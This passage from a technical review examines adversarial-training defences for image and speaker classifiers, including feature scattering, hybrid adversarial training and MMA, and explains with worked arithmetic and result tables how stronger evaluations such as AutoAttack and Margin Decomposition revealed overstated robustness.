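where η is the weight of the reward (Cuturi writes 1/λ). This problem has exactly one solution, and its entries have the form aᵢ · exp(−Cᵢⱼ/η) · bⱼ. Only the row factors a and the column factors b are still unknown. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until both match the required weights, as *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) explains.

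Take the batch of two with η = 0.3. The starting matrix exp(−C/η) is [[0.097, 0.368], [0.264, 0.135]].

1. Scale each row to add up to one half. This gives [[0.104, 0.396], [0.330, 0.170]], but the columns now add up to 0.435 and 0.565.
2. Scale each column to add up to one half. This gives [[0.120, 0.350], [0.380, 0.150]]. The rows are off again, at 0.470 and 0.530, but by less than the columns were.
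3. Repeat. The matrix settles at [[0.134, 0.366], [0.366, 0.134]].

This plan has a transport cost of 0.43, against 0.35 for the exact one, because the entropy reward keeps some mass on higher-cost routes. Zhang and Wang set the regularisation to 0.01. If that is η, the self-matches in the example receive about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ each, and the plan is effectively exact. It then differs noticeably from the exact plan only where costs differ by about 0.01 or less, as they may for several images of the same class whose logits point in almost the same direction.

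The rescaling uses only multiplications and sums over a matrix, which graphics processors do very fast. Zhang and Wang also tried another approximate solver, IPOT, and got similar results.

### The algorithm and its random start

One training update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, and compute the logits of the clean images.
2. Add random noise to every pixel, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
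3. Compute the logits of the noisy images, the cost matrix and the transport plan.
4. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the noisy images. Move every pixel by ε along the sign of its gradient, then clip it to within ε of its original value and to the valid range.
5. Update the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy of the perturbed images, using the correct labels.

Steps 3 and 4 can run several times. Zhang and Wang ran them once, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

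Without the random start in step 2, the attack would begin with a zero gradient. When no image has changed, matching each image to itself has zero cost. Costs are never negative, so D is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. TRADES needs a random start for the same reason. With Sinkhorn's approximation, the argument holds only roughly. As Cuturi points out, the regularised distance from a distribution to itself can be above zero, so its gradient may not be exactly zero. Step 4 uses only the gradient's signs, so even a tiny gradient would move every pixel by the full ε, but in a direction produced by the approximation.

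The noise also affects how far pixels move. If the noise shifts a pixel in the gradient's direction, the pixel then reaches the edge of the budget, and clipping stops it there. If the noise shifts it the other way, it lands somewhere between its original value and the edge. If the gradient's sign is independent of the noise, half the pixels shift by ε and the other half by ε/2 on average, so the mean shift is 0.75ε, compared with ε under FGSM.

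One NeurIPS reviewer understood the gradient in step 4 as holding the plan T fixed while the costs vary. For the exact distance, this is correct wherever the lowest-cost plan is unique. In the batch of two, the plan gives weight only to the swapped pairs, so the step moves perturbed image 1 away from *clean image 2*, and nothing pushes it away from its own clean version. Once this raises the cost of the swap enough, the lowest-cost plan changes, and so does the direction of the push.

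The released code, in *attack_methods.py*, computes the perturbation on a copy of the network in evaluation mode, where batch normalisation uses stored averages rather than the current batch's. The network then trains only on the perturbed images, so this is not mixed training. The attack uses the clean images only as reference points to move away from.

The second departure from ordinary adversarial training is in step 5, where Zhang and Wang smoothed the labels. With their smoothing factor of 0.5, about half of the target probability for an image of a cat goes to the other classes instead of to "cat". A reviewer had never seen such strong smoothing in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and asked them to train the standard method with it too. Any comparison has to use the same smoothing for both methods, because otherwise an effect of the labels could be mistaken for an effect of feature scattering.

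Feature scattering also loses the minimax objective's coverage of every allowed perturbation, because that coverage requires the attack and the training to use the same loss. In feature scattering, the attack increases transport distance and the training reduces cross-entropy, an arrangement known as bilevel optimisation. Even if the attack found the point of greatest transport distance exactly, low cross-entropy there wouldn't bound the cross-entropy anywhere else.

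Zhang and Wang argued that their training loss amounts to the clean loss plus a regularising penalty. Any adversarial training loss can be written this way, by calling the difference between the perturbed and the clean loss a penalty. Their penalty differs in that it doesn't split into one term per image.

### The margin loss in an attack

Feature scattering may miss the shortest way to an error. A margin loss takes aim at it. It measures the lead of the true class over its strongest rival, and HAT uses this version:

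L_M = Σᵢ −max( z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j + M, 0 )

The sum runs over the batch, z_y is the logit of the true class for example i, and M is the confidence margin. The attack raises L_M and so shrinks the true class's lead.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 6, the best wrong class has a logit of 2, and M = 50. The true class leads by 4, so the loss is −(4 + 50) = −54. When the two logits are equal, the loss is −50 and the attack continues. It stops only when the wrong class leads by 50, where the loss reaches its maximum of zero and the gradient vanishes. With M = 0, it would stop as soon as the predicted label changed.

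M therefore affects when the push ends, but not its strength or direction before then. If no wrong class ever gets 50 ahead of the correct one, M = 50 and M = 1,000 produce the same attack.

*Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Pal, Jati and colleagues, 2020), which introduced HAT, describes this term as a search for the least distorted perturbation. But HAT has no term that measures the perturbation's size, and only the budget ε limits it. The description fits Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which traded a loss of this kind against the size of the perturbation.

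### Training for a larger distance to the boundary

"Margin" can also mean how far an input has to move before its label changes. *MMA (max-margin adversarial) Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines this margin as the length of the shortest successful perturbation, δ*, and trains the network to increase it. HAT instead uses a margin loss to shape the perturbation and has no margin term in the loss that updates the weights.

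Ding and colleagues proved that gradients can be used to increase the margin, even though the boundary's location depends on the weights in a complicated way. Their method finds δ*, the smallest perturbation that takes an example to the boundary, and lowers the loss at the perturbed point. The true class and its rival have equal scores there, so lowering the loss makes the true class score higher and moves the boundary further from the example.

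For example, the cat photograph from the first section has a lead of 2, which falls by 100s when every pixel shifts by s in the worst direction, so the label flips at s = 0.02. If an update raises the lead at that point from 0 to 0.5 without changing the slope, the lead becomes 2.5 − 100s and the label flips at s = 0.025 instead.

The same classifier could be trained at a fixed ε = 0.03, beyond the boundary, where the lead is −1. One possible update changes the lead to 0.5 − 33.3s. This raises the lead at ε from −1 to −0.5 and lowers the loss there from 1.31 to 0.97, as adversarial training requires, but it also moves the boundary inwards from 0.02 to 0.015.

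Ding and colleagues proved that adversarial training on a margin loss increases an image's margin when ε equals that margin. When ε is smaller, training raises a lower bound on the margin. When ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink. They concluded that training at a large ε should start with a small one and increase it gradually.

MMA instead gives every image its own budget:

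1. Split the batch into images that the model currently gets right and images that it gets wrong.
2. For each image it gets right, run PGD with the perturbation length stored for that image.
3. Search along the line from the clean image through the result, by repeated halving, for the point where the label flips. Treat that point as δ* and store its length for next time.
4. Keep the perturbed image for training only if its length is below a threshold d_max.
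5. Update the weights on the cross-entropy of the wrongly classified clean images at full weight, the correctly classified clean images at one third, and the perturbed images at two thirds.

The clean images in step 5 help PGD find δ* during training, in addition to any effect they have on clean accuracy. When the network was trained without them, its loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding δ*. The clean term makes the loss steeper again.

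PGD finds only an approximate δ*, so an update may not enlarge the true margin. Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, measuring them with a 1,000-step attack. After PGD training with a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Fixed-budget training had pushed some images beyond 2.5 and left many others at the boundary, which is consistent with the theory. Since an attack can only overestimate the shortest distance to the boundary, the true shares below 0.05 may be higher for both methods.

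MMA uses cross-entropy to update the weights, even though its theory is about a margin loss. The gradient of the plain margin loss jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead, and Ding and colleagues found it unstable. They smoothed it by replacing the highest wrong logit with log Σ exp(z_j) over all the wrong classes, and proved that

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p_y) × gradient of the smoothed margin loss

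where p_y is the probability of the true class. The two gradients always point the same way and differ only in length. PGD takes the sign of the gradient and discards its length, so PGD on cross-entropy and PGD on the smoothed margin loss take the same steps, rounding errors aside. Used alone, a margin loss can differ from cross-entropy only by concentrating on one rival class, or by still having a gradient where (1 − p_y) has rounded to zero. Once an attack adds the two losses together, though, their lengths count.

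### Hybrid adversarial training

Pal and colleagues worked on speaker recognition, where a network has to tell who is talking. They reasoned that gradient attacks find only local maxima of the loss, and that the quality of these maxima limits the defence. Stronger perturbations should reach better ones. More diverse perturbations should expose more of the model's blind spots. The attack in HAT therefore raises a sum of three losses:

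L_adv = β · L_CE(x′, y) + γ · L_FS(x, x′) + ζ · L_M(x′, y)

L_CE is the cross-entropy, L_FS the optimal-transport distance D between the clean and perturbed batches, and L_M the margin loss. Pal and colleagues intended cross-entropy to supply information about class boundaries, feature scattering about the relations between recordings, and the margin loss to add strength. Feature scattering alone was weak against PGD and CW attacks in their tests. They argued that this was because it does not push features towards any particular class and cannot directly widen the gap between classes.

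The network then trains on a different loss, with two terms:

L = w₁ · L_CE(x, y) + w₂ · L_CE(x′, y)

Both sums have adjustable weights, which are easy to confuse. The weights β, γ and ζ mix *losses* and determine what kind of perturbation each recording receives, while w₁ and w₂ mix *examples* and set how much the clean and the perturbed recordings count in the update. Setting γ to 0 would remove feature scattering from the attack without changing the training mix. Setting w₁ to 0 would limit training to perturbed recordings, made by the same attack. In the previous section's terms, only the second sum makes HAT a form of mixed training. A result for HAT as a whole can't show which of the two mixtures produced it.

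Pal and colleagues trained a network with eight convolutional layers to recognise 251 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud. The part of the system that turns sound into a spectrogram is differentiable, so the attack could change the waveform itself. The settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack weights β, γ, ζ | 1, 1, 1 |
| Training weights w₁, w₂ | 1, 1 |
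| Confidence margin M | 50 |
| Attack steps | 10 |
| Budget ε (ℓ∞, on the waveform) | 0.002 |
| Step size | ε/5 = 0.0004 |
| Sinkhorn regularisation | 0.01 |
| Passes through the training data | 200 |

A perturbation of this size gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels, so the speech has roughly a thousand times the power of the perturbation.

For each batch, the algorithm starts from copies of the recordings that lie within ε of the originals. It computes L_adv, moves every sample of the waveform by ε/5 along the sign of the gradient, and projects the result back to within ε of the originals. After ten steps, it computes the two-term loss on the clean and perturbed recordings and updates the weights. The ten steps add up to 2ε, just enough to move a sample from one edge of its allowed range to the other.

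Pal and colleagues set out to defend against various kinds of attack, and they tested their method against both white-box attacks and black-box transfer attacks.

The case for diversity is incomplete, because summing the three losses gives the network one compromise perturbation per recording and update rather than three kinds of attack to learn from. Drawing one of the three losses at random for each batch would have produced more distinct attacks. Some of the variety HAT does add comes from the transport term, because a recording's perturbation depends on which others share its batch. In ensemble training, Tramèr and colleagues found that extra variety helped little, although that variety came from different networks rather than different losses.

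### What equal weights amount to

HAT may seem to treat its three losses alike because β, γ and ζ are all set to 1. The analysis below is derived from the printed formulas, not from measurements by Pal and colleagues.

Return to the example with logits 6 and 2, and assume that there are only two classes. The gradient of the margin loss with respect to the true logit has size 1. For cross-entropy the size is 1 − p_y, and with a lead of 4 this is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. So at equal weights the margin term pushes about 56 times as hard. The ratio changes as the attack makes progress:

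| Lead of the true class | Cross-entropy gradient | Margin gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 2.0 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 1 | 1.02 |

This imbalance between cross-entropy and the margin loss would be harmless with two classes, because both push in the same direction and the attack keeps only the sign of the gradient. With 251 speakers the directions can differ, because the margin loss raises the score of only the strongest rival speaker, while cross-entropy raises every rival's score in proportion to that rival's probability. Where the two gradients have opposite signs at a sample of the waveform, the larger one determines the sign of the sum. When the network classifies a recording confidently, the margin loss nearly always has the larger gradient. Cross-entropy has a substantial effect on the sign only when the label is close to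 flipping.

The transport term also has a small gradient. The gradient of a cosine distance with respect to the perturbed logits f′ can't exceed 1/‖f′‖, which is 0.16 for logits of 6 and 2. Close to the clean recording, the gradient is far below that limit.

The gap is even wider in the formulas as printed. Pal and colleagues average the cross-entropy over the batch but sum the margin loss, and the weights in the transport plan total 1 for the whole batch. For any single recording, the cross-entropy and transport terms are therefore divided by the batch size, while the margin term is not. With a batch of 64, for example, the ratio of 56 would become about 3,600. The program they ran may have averaged all three terms, in which case the ratio would stay at 56.

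With M = 50, the margin term stays active until a wrong speaker's score exceeds the correct speaker's by 50. With M = 0, it would drop out as soon as the label flipped, and only the other two terms would affect the rest of the ten steps.

On these assumptions, HAT's attack on confidently classified recordings is initially close to PGD on a margin loss, and the other terms mostly determine the perturbation at samples where the margin gradient is close to zero. Giving the losses equal influence would require rescaling each gradient to the same length before adding them, or choosing the weights to account for the gradients' sizes. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the smaller terms still improve the trained model, though they might, since small differences in the perturbations accumulate over 200 passes through the data. Pal and colleagues also trained networks with each loss alone and with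 each pair, which is a more direct test.

### Style, content and a target image

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, combined several losses for image classifiers in another way. They too objected that feature scattering has no mechanism for widening the gap between classes. Their attack picks a random image from a different class and makes the original resemble it, within the budget. It lowers a weighted sum of three terms:

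- a content loss, the squared difference between the network's internal features for the two images
- a style loss, the squared difference between their Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together and disregard where in the image this happens
- the cross-entropy towards the target image's class

This attack takes one step of size ε from the clean image. It needs no random start because the original and the target are different images, so the loss, unlike the transport distance, is not at its minimum before the image is perturbed.

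Unlike HAT, the method has its margin term in the training loss:

L_m = max( ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ − ‖F(x) − F(x_t)‖ + m, 0 )

F stands for the features at some layer, x_t is the target image and m is the required margin. The loss is zero once the clean image is closer to its own perturbed version than to the target by at least m. Training adds this loss to the cross-entropy of the perturbed image. The clean image therefore affects the update only as a point of comparison, and the total loss has no term for classifying it correctly.

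Naseer and colleagues chose the weights of their three attack losses by validation, keeping the values that worked best on held-out data. This is safer than setting every weight to 1 when the losses differ in scale as much as cross-entropy and the margin loss do. But the chosen weights depend on the attack used in validation, and weights that give the best robust accuracy against PGD may not be the best against an attack not used in validation.

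## Tests against attacks within the training budget

Zhang and Wang tested feature scattering, and Pal and colleagues tested hybrid adversarial training (HAT), using PGD and CW attacks with the same budget ε as in training. Both methods beat ordinary PGD training in these tests. Other researchers later attacked the feature-scattering network with better methods at the same budget. Its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 61% to less than 37%, below that of the PGD-trained network.

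### Feature scattering in its designers' tests

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang trained a wide residual network with feature scattering and compared it with a network trained on PGD examples, the method of Mądry and colleagues. Every attack had a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD20 | PGD100 | CW20 | CW100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
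| PGD | 85.7% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 78.4% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 62.4% | 60.6% |

Feature scattering raised accuracy by 15 to 26 points under the iterated attacks and by 4 points on clean images, using a one-step training attack instead of a seven-step one.

In the table, robust accuracy under the four iterated attacks varies by at most a point for the PGD-trained network, but ranges from 60.6% to 70.5% for the feature-scattering network. These figures are only upper bounds, so the wide spread for feature scattering means that some of the attacks missed many errors, and a better attack might find more.

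The evidence that weaker attacks overstate feature scattering's robustness was stronger on two other image datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, switching from PGD100 to CW100 cut the feature-scattering network's accuracy from 46.2% to 30.6%, while the PGD-trained network stayed at about 23%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 100 alone cut feature scattering's lead over PGD training from 15.0 points to 6.0. Under CW100, the lead was 3.5 points.

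Zhang and Wang also swapped out parts of the training attack on CIFAR-10:

| Perturbation used in training | Clean | PGD100 | CW100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Attack that uses the true label | 86.9% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Feature scattering, each image matched with itself | 87.4% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Feature scattering, each image matched equally with all | 90.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |
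| Feature scattering, optimal transport | 90.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

The version that matches each image with itself did about as well as the attack that uses the true label, so leaving out the labels barely helped by itself. The gain of roughly ten points appeared only with optimal transport.

Two rows show that something other than feature scattering was already raising the measured accuracy. Random noise had hardly helped in the experiments of Goodfellow and his co-authors, but here a network trained with it classified a quarter of the images correctly under CW100, where an ordinary network got none right. The version that attacks with the true label scored about ten points higher under PGD100 than the PGD-trained network in the first table. Both versions share only the rest of the recipe with feature scattering, including the heavy label smoothing.

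For a black-box test, Zhang and Wang made adversarial examples on other networks and used them to attack the defended one. Accuracy was 88.7% to 89.0% on examples from an undefended network, about a percentage point below clean accuracy, and 79.8% to 81.6% on examples from a second network trained with feature scattering. Both results are well above the white-box ones, which the researchers took as a sign that training had found a genuinely robust solution.

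### Hybrid training on 251 speakers

Pal and colleagues trained five networks of the same design to recognise the 251 speakers, each with a different defence or none. In their table, the FS attack raises the transport distance of feature scattering:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD10 | PGD40 | CW10 | CW40 | FS40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
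| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 14.86% | 9.59% | 17.01% | 12.37% | 77.50% |
| PGD10 | 97.30% | 88.78% | 78.22% | 75.55% | 77.42% | 75.34% | 96.35% |
| Feature scattering | 96.12% | 82.85% | 60.69% | 53.19% | 38.45% | 32.54% | 96.47% |
| HAT | 97.68% | 90.06% | 81.12% | 78.84% | 80.12% | 78.52% | 96.67% |

HAT has the best figure in every attack column, with a lead over PGD training of 3.29 points under PGD40 and 3.18 under CW40.

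The rows above it show that a network can resist one attack and fail against another within the same budget. The network trained with FGSM classified 57.04% of recordings correctly under FGSM but only 9.59% under PGD40. The network trained with feature scattering classified 96.47% correctly under a 40-step version of its own attack, slightly more than without any attack, but only 32.54% under CW40. The network trained with PGD was almost equally accurate under PGD40 and CW40, although its training had never used the CW attack's margin loss.

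Pal and colleagues call PGD10, CW10 and FS10 "seen" attacks and the 40-step versions "strong unseen" ones. The 40-step versions differ only in the number of steps, which is the mildest of the six senses of "unseen" set out earlier. HAT's training attack already includes the loss used by each test attack, so the results give little evidence of how HAT would fare against a new loss. HAT lost 2.28 points under PGD and 1.60 under CW when the attacks went from 10 steps to 40.

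### How firm the three-point lead is

The test set was a tenth of each speaker's recordings, or roughly 2,850 of the approximately 28,500 in the 100-hour part of LibriSpeech used here. HAT's lead of 3.29 points under PGD40 therefore amounts to about 94 recordings.

With 2,850 recordings, the standard error of an accuracy near 77% is about 0.8 points. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.1 points, and a 95% interval for the lead would run from 1.1 to 5.5 points. Both were tested on the same recordings, which usually makes the estimate of the difference more precise. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of test recordings.

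Chance variation in training is harder to rule out as an explanation for the differences between defences. Two runs of the same method from different random starts can give different results, and the table has only one figure per defence, with no spread over repeated runs.

HAT's lead also may not come from its three-part attack. Its training loss includes both clean and perturbed recordings, while Pal and colleagues describe ordinary adversarial training as minimising the loss on perturbed recordings alone. If their PGD baseline followed that description, it differed from HAT in the training mix as well as the attack.

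Their ablation comes closer to isolating the attack, provided the mix stayed the same throughout. They trained networks with each of the three losses alone and with each pair, and ranked them by accuracy under two attacks:

| Test | From lowest accuracy to highest |
|---|---|
| PGD10 | FS, margin, cross-entropy, FS + margin, cross-entropy + margin, cross-entropy + FS |
| CW10 | FS, margin, cross-entropy + margin, cross-entropy, cross-entropy + FS, FS + margin |

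Feature scattering was the weakest loss on its own, but adding it to either of the others helped under both attacks. The arithmetic in the previous section suggested that the margin term dominates HAT's attack, but it does not dominate completely, because adding feature scattering to the margin loss would then not have helped.

The margin loss has a weaker record. Adding it to cross-entropy helped against PGD but hurt against CW, even though CW itself uses a margin loss. This is hard to explain except by chance, which is quite possible with only one network per combination and sampling errors of almost a point. A difference of one place in these rankings is therefore weak evidence that one combination is better than another.

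### The black-box claim

Pal and colleagues also report that HAT beats PGD training under transfer attacks. The attacks had 40 steps, and the examples came from either the undefended network or the one trained with feature scattering:

| Source and attack | PGD training | HAT | HAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, PGD40 | 97.30% | 97.58% | 0.28 |
| Undefended, CW40 | 97.32% | 97.54% | 0.22 |
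| Feature scattering, PGD40 | 96.47% | 97.06% | 0.59 |
| Feature scattering, CW40 | 96.74% | 97.19% | 0.45 |

The PGD-trained network classifies 97.30% of clean recordings correctly. Its accuracy was the same on PGD40 adversarial examples generated from the undefended network, and 0.02 percentage points higher on CW40 examples. Because these attacks did no measurable damage, the test can't show which defence resists them better.

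HAT is also 0.38 points more accurate on clean recordings, which accounts for most of its lead. Relative to its own clean accuracy, it lost slightly more accuracy than PGD training on examples from the undefended network and slightly less on those from the feature-scattering network. Each of the four leads amounts to 6 to 17 recordings.

A harder test would have generated the adversarial examples on a second network trained with HAT, or at least on the PGD-trained one. Examples from a robust copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lowered that network's accuracy far more than examples from an undefended copy.

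### AutoAttack's verdict

Croce and Hein attacked Zhang and Wang's released CIFAR-10 network at the same budget. They thought PGD often overestimates robustness because it uses a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack includes a remedy for each.

The first remedy, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

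The second is a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the true class's lead, as in a margin loss, and the denominator removes the effect of scale. For logits of 6, 2 and 1, where the first is the true class's, the loss is −4/5 = −0.8. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.8, so inflating the logits can't mask the gradients.

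AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a version of DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. Its third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries to the model per image. The results for four networks were:

| Training | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
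|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| MMA | 84.36% | 50.12% | 41.74% | 42.47% | 55.53% | 41.44% | 47.18% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.60% |

MMA is the max-margin method of the previous section, which gives each image its own budget.

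PGD training and TRADES each scored about 3 points lower than originally reported. Feature scattering scored 24 points lower, which erased its apparent gain in robustness and put it 7.4 points below PGD training, although it is still almost 3 points better on clean images.

The four attacks gave very different accuracies for the feature-scattering network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 64.42%, even with its improved step sizes, so the cross-entropy loss was the main problem. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 59.12%, close to the 60.6% that Zhang and Wang had reported, so an evaluator who ran only that attack as a check would have confirmed the original claim.

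Targeting particular classes also lowered accuracy. An untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, while a targeted attack keeps pushing towards one class and then tries the next. In a separate comparison using the DLR loss, Croce and Hein found that targeting lowered accuracy from 48.96% to 37.29% for feature scattering and from 50.26% to 41.74% for MMA, but only from 46.03% to 44.28% for PGD training.

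### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) traces the many errors that ordinary PGD missed to the two parts of the margin loss. An attack on this loss tries to raise the score of the strongest wrong class, z_max, and lower the score of the true class, z_y. If the two aims call for opposite changes to the input, the attack follows the part with the larger gradient, even if the other part would have led to an error.

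A classifier with one input, x, and two classes can illustrate this. The numbers are invented, but Ma and colleagues describe this situation. The clean input is x = 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction.

| x | Score of the true class | Score of the wrong class | Lead of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| +2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At x = 0, a small step to the right lowers the true class's score at a rate of 2 and the wrong class's score at a rate of 0.5. The true class's lead shrinks at a rate of 1.5, so PGD moves right. It reaches x = 2, where the lead is 1 and the classifier is still correct. An attack that used only the wrong class's score would have moved left and found the error at x = −2.

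This conflict can occur separately at each pixel of an image. Ma and colleagues measure it with a gradient imbalance ratio. They take only the pixels where the two gradients point in opposite directions, group them by which gradient is larger, and add up the net gradient in each group. The ratio is the larger total divided by the smaller. For example, if the net gradient is 0.4 at a pixel where the true-class gradient is larger and 0.1 at one where the wrong-class gradient is larger, the ratio for those two pixels is 4.

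Networks trained with feature scattering had a much higher ratio than networks trained with PGD. However, the ratio doesn't measure how far off a robustness figure is. One defence with a higher ratio than another was still 11 points more robust.

A more direct test ran 20 steps of PGD on each part of the margin loss separately. Raising z_max alone worked less well than the full margin loss against a PGD-trained network, as expected, since it ignores z_y, but it worked better against the feature-scattering network. Cross-entropy did about as well against the feature-scattering network as lowering z_y alone, which suggests that the true-class term dominated that loss too.

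### The Margin Decomposition attack

Ma and colleagues turned this finding into an attack called Margin Decomposition (MD):

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, attack only one part of the margin loss. The part alternates from one restart to the next, so some restarts raise z_max and others lower z_y.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, attack the full margin loss from wherever the first stage ended.
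4. In both stages, begin with steps of 2ε and shrink them gradually towards zero.

The first stage moves the input out of the area where one gradient dominates the other, and the second stage searches for the error. On another imbalanced defence, reversing the stages made the attack weaker than leaving out the second stage did.

The PGD-trained network was almost as accurate under the new attack, MD (44.70%), as under PGD (45.32%). The feature-scattering network's accuracy fell from 69.35% under PGD to 42.16% under MD. A version of MD that targets each wrong class in turn lowered it to 36.72%, and an ensemble of four attacks lowered it to 36.25%, slightly below AutoAttack's figure.

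More computation doesn't make up for the bad direction of ordinary PGD's steps. Ma and colleagues ran PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts on 1,000 test images, and the feature-scattering network still classified 64.10% of them correctly. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, made the attack slightly weaker than plain PGD, leaving accuracy at 70.79%.

CW figures from different papers aren't directly comparable, because attacks of the same name can differ in step size and restarts. On the same released network, Ma and colleagues' 100-step CW attack left 69.56% accuracy, nine points above the figure that Zhang and Wang had reported for CW100.

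MMA has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its accuracy under the targeted MD attack was 41.45%, compared with 44.49% for PGD training. Its figures for the untargeted attack are uncertain, because Ma and colleagues may have swapped its row with that of a defence called Dynamic. The clean accuracies listed for the two defences in that table are the reverse of those in the later tables. Whichever row is MMA's, its accuracy was 4 to 6.5 points lower under MD than under PGD.

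They suggest that MMA causes imbalance by pushing the nearest decision boundary away until all the wrong classes are about equally far from the image. The network then treats the wrong classes almost alike, and their scores do little to guide an attack. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment that isolates this effect.

For scale, the best of the 17 defences attacked kept 62.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, the test behind the public leaderboard RobustBench. That defence used a redesigned wide residual network and many extra unlabelled training images. The comparison covers defences published up to 2021, so it doesn't show how well the best current defences perform.

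### An attack through the hidden layers

PGD normally uses only a network's final output. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu instead trained a small extra classifier on the output of one hidden layer and ran 100 steps of PGD on that classifier's loss. Disrupting the features at that layer also disrupted those in later layers, and often changed the network's final answer.

Yu and colleagues attacked several networks, including one trained with feature scattering and one trained with the stylized defence of Naseer and colleagues. Both had looked robust to PGD, but attacks on their hidden layers could reduce their accuracy much further. These attacks searched more effectively within the same threat model, since the perturbations stayed within the same ℓ∞ budget and a white-box attacker already has access to the hidden layers. Yu and colleagues then built a stronger attack that combines hidden-layer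 losses with momentum, decreasing step sizes and targeted classes.

### Label smoothing as a cause

Ma and colleagues in effect ran the control that a NeurIPS reviewer had asked Zhang and Wang for, standard adversarial training with equally strong label smoothing. They trained a wide residual network with ordinary training and with PGD training, each with and without smoothing of 0.5:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | MD |
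|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD, smoothed labels | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing seemed to add 10.86 points of robustness to the ordinary network and 5.83 to the PGD-trained one. Both gains vanished under the MD attack, and the ordinary network with smoothed labels had no robustness.

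Their explanation is that smoothed labels train the network to give every wrong class the same probability. For a picture of a cat, "dog" should then score no higher than "lorry", and small changes to the picture should have little effect on either score. The gradients of the wrong classes' scores shrink, and the true class's gradient dominates. In PGD training, the perturbed images counteract this because they resemble particular wrong classes, which may be why smoothing had a smaller effect there.

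This probably explains part of why noise and label-based attacks both gave suspiciously good results with smoothing switched on in Zhang and Wang's ablation. It doesn't explain all of feature scattering's results, which fell from 69.35% under PGD to 42.16% under MD. PGD training with equally smoothed labels scored lower under PGD, at 51.15%, but higher under MD, at 44.54%. Either feature scattering itself or another part of its recipe must therefore have widened the gap between measured and real robustness.

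Coupling the images in a batch through optimal transport added ten points to accuracy under CW100, but Zhang and Wang measured all versions with attacks that overestimated the final network's robust accuracy by at least 24 points. The coupling may have made the network more robust, or it may have made its errors harder for PGD to find.

### Soft labels in AVmixup

Soft labels can still have a legitimate use. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, argue that adversarial training fits its perturbed training examples too closely. In their model, the data have one reliable feature and many weak ones. Because the training set is small, some weak features look reliable by chance. Adversarial training relies on those and drives the weights of the other weak features to zero, although small positive weights would work better on new data. They identify two remedies, more varied attacks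 and softer labels, and choose softer labels.

Their method, AVmixup, first finds an ordinary adversarial perturbation δ for an image x. It then extends the perturbation by a factor γ of at least 1, which gives a point they call the adversarial vertex, and trains on a random point between the clean image and the vertex:

x̂ = x + (1 − α) · γ · δ

The number α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The label is also a mixture of two smoothed labels, one for the clean image and one for the vertex, with different degrees of smoothing.

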